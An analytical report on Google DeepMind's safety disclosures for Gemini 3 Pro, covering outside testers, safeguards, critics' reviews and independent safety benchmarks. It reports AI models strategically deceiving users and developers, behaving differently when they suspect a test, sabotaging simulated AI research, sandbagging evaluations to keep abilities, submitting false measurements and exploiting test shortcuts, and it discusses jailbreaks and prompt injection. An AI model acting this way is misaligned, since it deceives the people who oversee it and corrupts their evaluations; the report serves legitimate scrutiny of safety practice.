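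In a later study of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind researchers examined test runs in which the model's reasoning showed that it considered the situation artificial. The model acted unethically less often than usual when it thought the situation was a safety test or a trap, but more often when it thought it was a puzzle or fiction. The researchers had not shown that the model's interpretation caused the difference, but they warned that misbehaviour may be either more or less common in real use than in such tests.

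In real use, Gemini 3 Pro sometimes mistook real situations for artificial ones. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a newsletter post published two days after the launch, describes one case. While editing a nonfiction article, the model decided that the text must be fiction, partly because it had been told that the date was November 2025 and believed that this was in the future. Its training data ended in January 2025, which probably contributed to the confusion. If such mistakes are common, the model may behave more similarly in tests and in real use than critics of testing fear, but it may also take real consequences less seriously.

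How much this matters depends on how often it happens, and Google gives no rate for Gemini 3 Pro. Rates can vary widely between models. Hobbhahn cites 1–2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. If Google had published a rate for each of its tests, and separate results for the runs in which the model showed awareness, readers could have seen which findings to discount.

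### Safeguards against weapons and cyber misuse

Google added safeguards against CBRN and cyber misuse as a precaution, although Gemini 3 Pro had not reached either CCL. Google DeepMind describes several kinds:

- **Limits on answers.** Google says its measures "may include" filters that influence how the model responds to certain requests, further training to follow safety guidelines, and screening of what users enter.
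- **Protection against prompt injection,** in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Google uses software to detect such instructions, removes suspicious links, and asks users to confirm some actions.
- **Testing of the safeguards.** Teams inside and outside Google look for jailbreaks, including "universal" ones that work on many different requests.
- **Protection against theft.** Google controls access to the model's parameters, secures its buildings and computers, monitors for intrusions and pays people who report vulnerabilities.

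Google also says the model should refuse to give concrete help with an attack but may give abstract or generic information of the kind found in a textbook. It may also help with education, research and defence. In cybersecurity, for example, it may analyse a publicly known vulnerability or discuss general attack methods, as long as the request does not target a specific organisation and the information is easy to find online.

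This is a sensible policy, since defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. But Google gives no figures for how well the safeguards enforce it, such as how often the model refused dangerous requests, how often jailbreaks succeeded, how long testers took to find one, or how often the filters blocked legitimate work. Because of the phrase "may include", readers also cannot be sure which limits on answers were active at launch. In version 3, Google names refusal rates and resistance to jailbreaks as evidence a safety case could use, so it knew these measurements would be informative.

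Google's conclusion that the model was below every CCL rests on the model's abilities, so the missing figures do not weaken it. They matter more for cyberattacks, where the model reached the alert threshold and Google said that its safeguards "substantially reduce the risk posed", a statement readers cannot check without the figures.

### Who approved the launch

Google says it based its risk assessment on internal and external tests, and reviewed and approved the launch through its "internal decision making processes". It does not name the people or committee responsible, give the date of the decision, or say whether anyone objected or attached conditions. In version 3.1 of the framework, Google DeepMind added a short governance section that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and a procedure for escalating difficult cases, but it still did not identify who has the final say over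 a release.

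## The outside testers and what they were able to check

Outsiders tested Gemini 3 Pro in every risk area that the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) covers, and Google used their findings when it decided that the model had not reached any Critical Capability Level (CCL). The FSF report calls the testers "third party evaluator(s)", which does not show whether one group or several did each test. Google named some of the testers elsewhere but has not said which tests each one ran.

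### Who the testers were

In the launch post of 18 November, Hassabis and colleagues wrote that Google had given "early access to bodies like the UK AISI", and that Apollo, Vaultis, Dreadnode "and more" had assessed the model independently. Google had given TIME the same three names in August as testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 11 December, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) listed the three again among the partners that test Google's models, including Gemini 3.

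"Early access" almost certainly means access before the public release. That would be an improvement on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which UK AISI received only after release. But neither Google nor the British government has given a date, so the institute could have had the model for a month or for a few days. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a parliamentary question from January. The questioner assumed that Google had provided Gemini 3 before deployment, and asked whether four other developers had done the same with their latest models. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on the models it tests or has access to, because of commercial and security sensitivities.

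UK AISI publishes some results, such as its finding that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks. Google does not attribute any finding on Gemini 3 Pro to the institute. In December, Google and the institute agreed to extend their work from testing to joint research, with shared access to Google's models and data. But the government calls its memorandum with Google DeepMind non-binding, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), and Isaac and Larter do not promise to publish the institute's results for each model.

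Apollo Research specialises in studying scheming by AI models, and tests models for several developers before release. Its *Scheming research* lists the assessments it has contributed to developers' system cards. As of July 2026, the list included no Gemini model, though it covered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, including one that OpenAI released on the same day as Gemini 3 Pro.

Dreadnode is a security company that sells tools for simulating attacks on AI systems and a training ground for AI agents that specialise in hacking. According to SecurityWeek, its founders are Will Pearce, who used to lead AI red-teaming at Nvidia, and Nick Landers, a former head of research at the security firm NetSPI. Very little public information is available about Vaultis, and Google has not described its speciality. None of the three appears to have published its own account of testing Gemini 3 Pro.

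The parliamentarians had asked in their letter for testers' names and dates for each release. Google named four testers on launch day, but the phrases "bodies like" and "and more" show that the list is incomplete. Readers can't tell, for instance, whether the US government's testing body took part. Google did not provide any of the dates the parliamentarians had requested.

Under the Seoul commitments, companies need only explain how outsiders take part, and Google explained this better than it had in the spring. It disclosed that a government body had access, described what the outside testers did in each area, and summarised what they found.

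### What they found about weapons and cyberattacks

In chemistry and biology, the outside testers red-teamed the model with attack scenarios, much as Google's own experts did. They found that it could save time for people with technical training. For people with less training, it had "minimal and sometimes negative utility", because its answers lacked detail and added little to open sources. Google does not explain the negative cases, but presumably the model misled some users. The finding about trained people is more worrying, and Google does not say how much time they saved.

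The radiological and nuclear testers rated the model's potential for malicious misuse as moderate, the second step on a four-step scale that runs from minimal to catastrophic. Google considered this consistent with its own finding of minimal uplift. Both can be true, since accurate nuclear information from the model could help an attacker even if it adds little to what is already online. But Google did not publish definitions of the four steps, so readers don't know what would have raised the rating to "significant".

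None of the named organisations is an obvious match for these findings. UK AISI may have done the chemical and biological work, because it ran such tests on OpenAI's GPT-5, but this is a guess.

The cyber testers based their tasks loosely on MITRE ATT&CK and the Unified Kill Chain, two public frameworks for describing what attackers do. Gemini 3 Pro was faster than people at some tasks, such as using a tool for a well-defined purpose or basic reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). It did better on easy tasks than on hard ones, but so does almost any model, and without success rates we can learn little about Gemini 3 Pro from this. The model had solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in Google's own tests, so it would have been useful to know whether the outsiders' hard tasks were harder than Google's or the model did worse on them for some other reason.

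Dreadnode is the most likely source of the cyber finding, given its business, though UK AISI also runs cyber tests and Google may have used firms it did not name. Irregular, a prominent firm in the field, published a post about the model releases of late November called *A Frontier Fortnight*. The post does not help identify the source, because it describes the company's work on OpenAI's and Anthropic's new models but mentions Gemini 3 Pro only as a release.

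### What they found about extremism

The largest outside test used about 75,000 prompts on radicalisation, extremism and harm to democracy, with an emphasis on how malicious people might use the model. The testers built their own AI classifier to sort the answers, and subject experts validated it. Google reports that the overall rate of "overtly harmful" answers was low but does not give the figure. No public information links the test to any of the named organisations.

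An average over so many prompts can hide a serious weakness. Suppose 1,000 of the 75,000 prompts asked the model outright to write extremist propaganda, and it complied every time but answered everything else safely. The overall rate of unsafe answers would be only 1.3%.

A later test gives some reason to worry about this. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked recent models to try to persuade users of positions ranging from harmless ones to support for radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models complied with almost none of the requests on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, even without a jailbreak.

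The two results could both be true. Google's testers used an earlier version of the model and probably a much wider mix of prompts, and they may have counted only the worst answers as "overtly harmful". Neither test measured whether the model's arguments changed anyone's mind, which is what the manipulation CCL is about. Still, a reader who saw only Google's sentence would have expected the model to refuse most requests for extremist persuasion, and in the test by Kowal and colleagues it complied with most of them.

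### What they found about sabotage and deception

Outside testers also examined whether Gemini 3 Pro could cause a catastrophe by sabotaging AI research. They were concerned that a scheming model working inside an AI company might corrupt the development of its successors. They found Gemini 3 Pro better at such sabotage than earlier Gemini models, but it did not consistently succeed when the sabotage took many steps. They thought it unlikely that the model could cause catastrophic harm this way on its own, and Google's experts agreed.

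In related tests of what the model tends to do, the testers put it in situations where it could gain an advantage by deceiving a user or developer about its actions, and in simulated AI research where nobody was monitoring it. They found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google does not describe those circumstances or say how often the model deceived people in them. It also gives no result for the simulated research, so readers don't know whether the model sabotaged work when nobody was monitoring it.

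This is the most critical finding in the FSF report, but the table of key results near the beginning omits it. The table's entry for misalignment gives only the scores from Google's own ability tests.

Google replied that the behaviour could affect users in rare situations when the model works as an agent, but that severe harm was very unlikely because the model is weak at stealth and situational awareness. This is a reasonable answer about catastrophic harm, but it is less reassuring for ordinary users. In Google's stealth tests, the model has to get past a system that is looking for misconduct. An agent needs much less skill to mislead a busy programmer by falsely saying it has checked its work, because the programmer may not be looking for misconduct.

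Apollo Research is the strongest match, although this is still an inference. Apollo says it tested several OpenAI models for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. It usually concludes that a model is probably incapable of causing catastrophic harm through scheming, which is close to what Google reports about sabotage.

If Apollo did run these tests, its work for OpenAI shows how much more readers could have learned. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 deceived people less often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, and gives examples. GPT-5 submitted false measurements to auditors to avoid breaking a regulation, broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools, and deliberately did badly in tests so that it would keep its abilities. Similar examples for Gemini 3 Pro could have helped a company planning to use it as an agent judge whether its own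 work resembled the "limited circumstances".

Google says it checked whether the outside tests had exposed deficiencies in its risk assessment, and concluded that they "confirmed the effectiveness of the current approach". It describes the outside results on weapons, cyberattacks and AI research as consistent with its own. Readers cannot check these claims, because the only figure Google published from any of the outside work on Gemini 3 Pro is the number of prompts in the extremism test.

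### The terms on which they worked

Google says the outside groups worked independently and chose their own methods. Choosing methods is an important part of independence, but an outside test is also limited by the testers' access and time, and by which version of the model they get. Payment matters because a tester may want the developer's business again. The right to publish matters most for readers, because it lets a tester correct a developer's summary that is too favourable.

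According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to give qualified outside evaluators enough time, computing power and information. Evaluators should also get adequate access to the model, which can include its internal activity, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. The companies may not store or analyse the evaluators' test data without permission.

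Google has not published its terms for Gemini 3 Pro. The best guide is the information the institute collected about the previous generation from a survey of AI companies and from their published documents.

| | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenAI, GPT-5 | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | Not named individually | Nine named, including two government bodies | UK AISI and Apollo Research |
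| Deepest access | Safety filters off | Safety filters off and no training to refuse harmful requests | Not specified |
| Longest continuous access | More than three and up to five weeks | More than two and up to three weeks | Not specified, but UK AISI got access a week before release |
| Version tested | Preview dated 6 May | Early versions and final launch candidates | Early versions |
| Publication | Google wrote the reports | Testers could publish pre-release work with OpenAI's approval | Testers could publish after Anthropic's review |

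Google's longest period of access for testers was longer than OpenAI's. Google allowed testers more queries than ordinary customers, but still capped the number. It did not log or keep testers' prompts or the model's answers unless the testers agreed to share them.

Google gave its outside testers only "black-box" access, so they could send prompts and read the answers but not inspect the model's internal calculations. They could switch off the filters around the model, but the model itself was still trained to refuse some requests. When such a model refuses to help with a weapon, a tester may not know whether it could have helped. OpenAI avoided this problem by giving at least one tester a version of its model without that training.

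Which version was tested matters particularly for Gemini 3 Pro, because the outside testers, like some of Google's own, had only the "similar earlier version". Google found that the final version was no more capable, which is a fair reason to apply findings about what the earlier version can do, such as its hacking skills, to the released model. It is a weaker reason to apply findings about how the earlier version behaves, because a developer can change how often a model deceives people or refuses requests without changing its abilities much. The released model might have been more or less honest than the one the outsiders tested.

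Google paid the testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro for their time. Payment alone does not make a result unreliable, but Google also received their raw data and analyses, rated the severity of the harms itself, and wrote the reports. The published answers mention no right for testers to release their own account, and without one, testers have little chance to object to Google's wording.

OpenAI and Anthropic kept a good deal of control too. OpenAI had the final say over its system card, and outside testing of GPT-5 finished only after the company had begun using the model widely internally. Both companies could ask for changes before a tester published. Even so, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a full report on GPT-5, and Apollo published its own. In February 2026, Apollo said publicly that it had declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. If a tester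 had declined to assess Gemini 3 Pro, Google's documents would not necessarily have shown it.

### The laboratory trial

Panoplia Laboratories is the only outside organisation that Google DeepMind credits by name with a safety study in the FSF report. Panoplia ran a randomised trial in a laboratory to see whether older AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, made novices more successful than the internet alone did. Google wanted to fill a gap in its other biology tests, which could not show whether a model's answers would help someone with no laboratory experience. Google considered the preliminary results but did not say what they were.

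Panoplia, now called Active Site (METR, 2026), published the full results three months after Gemini 3 Pro's release. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, who worked in four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. They turned off the models' safety classifiers, provided no protocols, and had assessors judge the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

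The main measure was whether a participant completed three tasks that together model the core of building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a relatively safe virus that cannot reproduce on its own. Four people with AI models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) succeeded.

This supports Google's view that Gemini models of that generation did not turn novices into capable virologists. But too few people in either group succeeded to show that the models made no difference. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Given the rates they saw, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one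 or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

The smaller steps show signs of a modest benefit. The group with AI models did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, a slight hindrance, to 2.62.

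Novices got much more help from AI on tasks they could do on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On three of the four sets of tasks with an expert comparison, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet. AI probably helped less in the laboratory because the work there also demanded manual skill and judgment. In the laboratory trial, participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

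One of the trial's funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google DeepMind helped found. The forum and another funder, Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The researchers reduced the risk of bias by registering their plan in advance, having an independent statistician assign the groups, and keeping the analysts unaware of who had used AI. They published their methods and results in far more detail than Google gave for any of the other outside tests.

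The trial is only indirect evidence about Gemini 3 Pro. Participants could switch freely between companies' models, so the published comparison does not isolate the effect of Gemini. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst that leading models could do. They also found that people who used AI had trouble assembling DNA partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which suggests that a newer model might have helped more. Gemini 3 Pro's most notable gain in Google's biology tests was on questions about that kind of work, the Cloning Scenarios part of LAB-Bench.

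## November and December 2025: how critics and independent tests judged the documents

Outsiders asked whether Google's documents were open and whether Gemini 3 Pro was safe. The answers can differ, because a developer can publish alarming results in full or withhold reassuring ones. The most detailed review judged the documents evasive but found no severe danger in the model. In independent tests, Gemini 3 Pro behaved less safely than its main rivals in several respects, although it did very well on a test about self-harm. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) did not cover the model, because the institute stopped collecting evidence ten days before the launch.

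### Zvi's complaint about withheld figures

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes long reviews of new AI models, went through both documents section by section. He called the FSF report "highly frustrating to read" and accused Google of repeatedly withholding key information or making it hard to understand. He still thought Gemini 3 Pro was excellent, did not consider its release a mistake, and was thinking of making it his everyday model.

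Zvi's main complaint is accurate. Google did not say how often the model used manipulative tactics, how often it gave harmful answers in the outside test on extremism, or how many people it persuaded. He also thought Google presented its everyday safety results much less well than OpenAI and Anthropic present theirs.

He also inferred that the missing numbers must be bad, since Google would have published good ones. That is possible, but Google also left out figures that would not have hurt it, such as the number of experts who red-teamed the model on weapons. Four months later it published many of the missing manipulation figures in the study by Akbulut and colleagues. A habit of publishing little would explain the gaps about as well as a wish to hide bad results.

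Zvi also asked whether the safeguards work, and complained that Google didn't say. He is right about this too, since Google could have published test results without showing attackers how to break the safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research group FAR.AI, later compared safeguards by how much it cost to break them. It reports that those of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a later model, cost far less to break than those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

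### His reading of the weapons and cyber results

Zvi noticed that Google had changed its CBRN threshold between Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which set off the alert, and Gemini 3 Pro, which did not. He asked Gemini 3 about the passage and agreed with its answer that Google's decision was "scientifically defensible but structurally risky". His suspicion of the change is reasonable because Google never compared the old and new thresholds, though it did disclose the change in the same paragraph as the result.

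According to Zvi, Google decided that things were basically fine unless the model could provide "consistent and verified details". That phrase does not appear in the FSF report and may have come from Gemini's interpretation. Google DeepMind wrote that the model's answers lacked the novelty, completeness and detail that would significantly help an attacker.

His more interesting objection is that Google is relying on the model's lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up by doing laboratory work and seldom write down. He thinks Google has no good plan for noticing when that changes. The laboratory trial with novices is the beginning of a plan, but it ran for eight weeks and covered only older models. If a new model suddenly became much better at teaching laboratory skills, a trial like that would probably reveal it too late to affect the release.

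Zvi objected that when Gemini 3 Pro nearly completed the old cyberattack test, Google pointed to a new one "which we aren't showing you at all". This is overstated. Google described the new test and gave the overall result, but didn't report how far the model got in each simulated attack.

Zvi was also troubled that the model had found unintended shortcuts in two of the old challenges, which he described as hacking the hacking test. The shortcuts are stronger evidence of ability than of bad behaviour, because much of hacking consists of finding ways in that nobody planned for. Google's experts judged it only likely that the model could win without the shortcuts, but Zvi wrote that Google had confirmed it. Google does not report rerunning the challenges with the shortcuts closed.

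He concluded that Gemini 3 probably gives attackers substantial help and that Google was playing this down. His evidence included Anthropic's recent reporting on real attacks. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* summarises a case in which criminals used Anthropic's Claude Code to automate 80–90% of the tasks in a hacking operation. If every task cost the same, that would cut the attackers' costs by a factor of five to ten. The real saving was probably smaller, because repetitive tasks are the cheapest and the easiest to automate. The case involved a different company's model, but it shows why a model's failure to complete an attack alone is only limited reassurance.

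Even so, Zvi did not believe Gemini 3 posed a "frontier safety problem", meaning a severe risk of the kind the framework covers. This is consistent with his view on cyberattacks only if the model's help with them falls short of causing severe harm, which is also what Google concluded. He and Google mostly disagree here about how much Google should have told readers.

### The manipulation study and the odds ratios

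Zvi praised Google for testing manipulation at all. He thinks other leading developers are wrong not to treat it as one of their main severe risks. He was much less happy with how Google did the testing.

His best objection concerns the odds ratios of 3.44 and 3.57 for the chatbot against the flashcards. He wrote that such ratios could mean anything from almost universal success to almost none. The arithmetic bears him out. If a share *p* of the flashcard readers changed their minds and the odds ratio is *R*, the share of chatbot users who did so is:

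*Rp* / (1 − *p* + *Rp*)

With a ratio of 3.5, if 5% of the flashcard readers changed their minds, about 16% of the chatbot users did, or 11 more people in every hundred. If 50% of the readers changed their minds, about 78% of the chatbot users did, or 28 more in every hundred.

A ratio of this size can describe a large effect. In the finance experiments of the later study by Akbulut and colleagues, for example, the difference between 35% and 65% equals an odds ratio of about 3.4. The November study used different topics, so its percentages may have been quite different.

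However, Zvi misread the study's design. He wrote that the model in the control condition helped users reach a decision, and objected that Google had compared a model told to persuade people with one that was not persuading at all. He was describing the control for the simulated conversations. In the study with human participants, the control group read the flashcards, so they did encounter some persuasion.

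His underlying point still holds after the correction. One group talked with a persuader that could use manipulative tactics, and the other read fixed text. Because there were several differences between the groups, Google could not tell how much of the effect came from the tactics. Akbulut and colleagues addressed this by adding a chatbot with the same goal but instructions not to deceive anyone.

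He also doubted Google's finding of no significant difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kowal and colleagues, at FAR.AI, later made the same criticism in more detail. They noted that Google's chart showed the odds of changing someone's belief roughly doubling on average from the older model to the newer one, but that some error bars spanned almost the whole chart. They thought the most likely explanation was that Gemini 3 Pro is more persuasive and the study had too few participants to prove it.

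An increase is the best guess from those numbers, though error bars that wide are also compatible with no change. Google's summary, that the model showed "no significant uplift versus prior models", is statistically correct but easy to misread as a finding of no increase. For a safety decision, it matters more whether the largest plausible effect would still be below the alert threshold. Google said the results did not come near the threshold, but did not say whether this was true of the top of the error bars or only of the averages.

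Zvi raised two further doubts that Google's documents do not resolve. The new model did worse than the old one at getting people to act, and he wondered whether it had sometimes refused to try. If so, the score would reflect refusals, which someone might be able to overcome, rather than ability. He also thought a short conversation in an experiment was a poor model of the real danger, which he expects to come from assistants that people have come to rely on for advice, email and planning.

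### His reading of the AI research and misalignment results

Zvi accepted Google's conclusion that Gemini 3 Pro was not close to automating AI research, but he was slightly too impressed by the scores behind it. He wrote that the model had two hours to match what a person did in eight. On most problems, Google took the best of 16 two-hour attempts, a total of 32 hours. Someone with enough computers could run the attempts in parallel and finish in two hours, but the model did not do eight hours' work in a single attempt.

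On misalignment, he objected that Google tested stealth and situational awareness, abilities that would make a misaligned model more dangerous, rather than misalignment itself. He would keep the tests but rename the section. His description is fair. Google had good reason to test these abilities, but the label matters because a reader who sees "Misalignment" and "CCL not reached" in the summary table could easily think Google had found the model's aims to be sound.

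Zvi also challenged Google's argument that the model's weakness at stealth and situational awareness made severe harm from its deception very unlikely. He would not expect a highly capable, severely misaligned model to turn out well even if it lacked both abilities. Google's argument depends on people noticing misconduct in time to stop it. That is plausible if the model has limited powers and is closely supervised, but less so if it works quickly and nobody checks its work.

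Google penalised long written reasoning when training the model and made exceptions to its rule against basing other rewards on that reasoning. Both practices might make the reasoning harder to read, so Zvi was too generous when he reported that Google was doing nothing that might have this effect.

### What other readers noticed

Several readers focused on what the documents left out. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reported that the model could reliably recite the BIG-bench canary string. The makers of BIG-bench, a large collection of AI tests, put this unique sequence of characters in their files so that developers could find the files and remove them from training data. The post took the model's recall of the string as a sign that Google had probably trained it on a broad set of test material, which could inflate its scores.

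The evidence is suggestive, but people also quote the string on ordinary web pages, so a model could learn it without being trained on the test questions. Google lists several kinds of filtering in its model card but does not say whether it removed test questions.

In a discussion of the same post, one reader asked whether Google's safety staff had known that the model often mistakes reality for a test and, if so, why the card did not list this as a limitation. Google knew at least part of this. The FSF report gives examples of the model identifying its surroundings as artificial, but they came from tests and training, where that was correct. Neither document warns users that the model may also treat a real task as artificial.

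Splitting the information between two documents also made results harder to find. The maker of a website that tracks AI capabilities said that Gemini models were underrepresented there partly because Anthropic publishes more data, and that no virology result was available for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had published one in a chart in the FSF report.

A reader of Zvi's review noted that Google had done better than with Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it published the safety results at release rather than a month later. But the reader was disappointed by how little Google said about outside testing.

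### Google's response

Google does not seem to have answered Zvi's review publicly. The closest it comes is on the *Frontier Safety* page, where Google DeepMind says readers can see "the full results from our evaluations and mitigation plans" in its safety reports. The page lists the April 2026 version of the framework, so Google was still making this statement months after the criticism.

The statement is not accurate for Gemini 3 Pro. The FSF report contains more than the model card, including charts of scores and details of the methods, but it summarises several evaluations in a sentence or two without any numbers. Google could defend some of the omissions on security grounds, as it did when it withheld its threat models in August, but those grounds would not justify omitting the share of people who changed their minds after reading flashcards. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*,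 Zvi made the same complaint about the severe-risk tests of the model's successor, writing that "we don't get details".

### The Center for AI Safety's risk index

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, launched a public dashboard in the weeks after Gemini 3 Pro's release. The center ran the same tests on each company's models, which avoids comparing figures that companies produced by different methods. The dashboard's risk index is the average of six scores from 0 to 100, where lower is safer.

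| Test | What it measures | Nearest result in Google's documents |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, refusal set | Whether a model answers hazardous biology questions | A score for virology knowledge, with no refusal rate |
| Agent Red Teaming | How well it resists attempts to bypass its safety training | A claim of improvement, with no figure |
| Humanity's Last Exam, miscalibration | How far its stated confidence exceeds its accuracy | Accuracy only |
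| MASK | Whether pressure makes it give answers it knows are false | None |
| Machiavelli | Strategic deception in text-based scenarios | The outside testers' finding of deception, with no figure |
| TextQuests Harm | Intentionally harmful actions in text adventure games | None |

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released a week after Gemini 3 Pro, had the best score, 33.6. Gemini 3 Pro ranked ninth, but the newsletter doesn't include its score. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, listed jailbreaks, help with bioweapons, overconfidence, deception and harmful actions by agents, and wrote that on safety "Gemini is worse than GPT, Claude, and Grok". Zvi agreed that Gemini 3 Pro was relatively unsafe in practical use.

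The center also ranked Gemini 3 Pro first for capability on both text and images. Hendrycks called it the largest leap in a long time, according to Zvi's follow-up post, *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*. Claude Opus 4.5 came close behind in capability, so high capability does not explain Gemini 3 Pro's poor safety rank.

The index does not contradict Google's finding that the model was below every CCL, because most of the six tests measure how a model behaves, while the CCLs mainly concern what it could enable someone to do. The newsletter blurs this difference by describing Google's cyber result as evidence of risky behaviour, even though Google had told the model to hack into test systems and measured how well it did.

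The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ranked third on the index despite scoring 80 on hazardous virology questions. The index weights its six scores equally, so the virology score adds only about 13 points to the average, and an equally bad score in a text adventure would add the same amount. The ranking is a useful warning about Gemini 3 Pro's general behaviour, but it does not show which of the six problems was worst.

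Google DeepMind had called Gemini 3 Pro its "most secure model yet". This claim compares the model with Google's earlier ones, so it could be true even if competitors' models were safer. Testing it would require results for Gemini 2.5 Pro under the same conditions, which the newsletter's discussion of the ranking does not include.

### Other independent tests

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five general-purpose models with text prompts. It used standard safety tests, known attack methods, prompts in 18 languages, and questions based on three sets of regulations or official guidelines. Higher scores indicate greater safety.

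| Model | Standard tests | Under attack | 18 languages | Regulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6% | 54.3% | 77.5% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1% | 41.2% | 67.0% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2% | 33.4% | 64.0% | 77.1% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.1% | 31.4% | 51.8% | 64.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6% | 46.4% | 46.0% | 46.0% |

Ma and colleagues called Gemini 3 Pro's performance "strong but uneven". It came second on standard tests, but its score fell by more than half under attack. They noticed that it often recognised a harmful request only after partly complying, and then added a warning. With prompts that included images, it came third, behind GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL.

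Gemini did better in these results than on the risk index. It beat Grok on three of the four text measures, whereas Hendrycks had ranked it below Grok overall. The tests were different and the versions of Grok may have been too, so neither ranking refutes the other. Ma and colleagues did not test a Claude model, which probably improved Gemini's position.

Other testers also reported jailbreaks soon after launch, as they do for nearly every new model. Notebookcheck covered one South Korean start-up's claim that it had obtained dangerous instructions from the model.

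Gemini 3 Pro's best result came from a test of how chatbots respond to people in crisis. Koetsier reported in *Gemini 3 Just Scored 100% On A Critical Test* that it was the first model to get a perfect score on CARE, which checks whether a model avoids harmful advice, acknowledges distress and guides people towards real help. Sean Dadashi, a co-founder of Rosebud, created the test and had found that 22 earlier models all failed important parts of it. The test is narrow, but its subject matters a great deal for an app with hundreds of millions of users.

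Zvi's complaint that the model makes things up also has some support. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models technical questions, adding a point for each right answer, subtracting one for each wrong answer and leaving the score unchanged when a model declines to answer. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 out of a possible 100, the best of the models covered in *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*. It got 54% of the questions right. It gave wrong answers to 88% of the rest, which works out to about 40 wrong answers and six declined questions per 100.

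Claude Opus 4.5 scored 10 and gave a wrong answer in 58% of such cases, so it answered fewer questions correctly but was much more likely to decline to answer than to give a wrong answer. In the model card, Google says only that Gemini 3 Pro "may exhibit" hallucinations. Zvi also accused Gemini 3 Pro of flattering its users. One of his readers replied that its results on Spiral-Bench, which tests for flattery and the encouragement of delusions, were middling but perhaps a little better than Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

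Kowal and colleagues' test of persuasion on extreme topics challenged Google's claim of improved security most sharply, because it included the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Leading models almost always refuse direct requests for help with a crime, but many had agreed to persuade someone else to commit one. Gemini 2.5 Pro had tried to persuade the user in 35% of the clearly harmful cases, compared with about 90% for Gemini 3 Pro.

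That figure is for the setting in which the model reasons least before answering. When it reasoned more, the rate fell to about 25%, below the older model's 35%. So whether Gemini got worse depends partly on the setting, but at both settings it tried far more often than GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, which almost never did. The wording of the instructions mattered less. When the researchers removed a sentence calling the task a research study and another urging the model to persuade as if its life depended on it, Gemini 3 Pro still tried in 75% of cases.

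Kowal and colleagues also tested successive versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that the rate rose and fell sharply, with no overall trend. Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model that Google released in December, complied much less often than Gemini 3 Pro. At least for this kind of request, a safety result for one Gemini version is weak evidence of how the next will behave.

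## How safety and transparency indexes graded Google, July 2025 to July 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades leading AI companies' safety practices about twice a year. Google DeepMind came third in the last three rounds, with a C- and then two Cs. A team led from Stanford University scores how much AI companies disclose, and it ranked Google fifth of 13 in December 2025. None of these results is a verdict on the Gemini 3 Pro documents alone, but the institute's reviewers had material from the FSF report when they graded Google in 2026.

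### How the institute produces its grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, compares nine companies on 37 practices, called indicators, in six areas. The institute's staff chose the indicators and gathered evidence from model cards, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent each company a questionnaire on matters that companies seldom publish, such as whistleblowing policies and the terms for outside testers. Google was one of five companies that replied.

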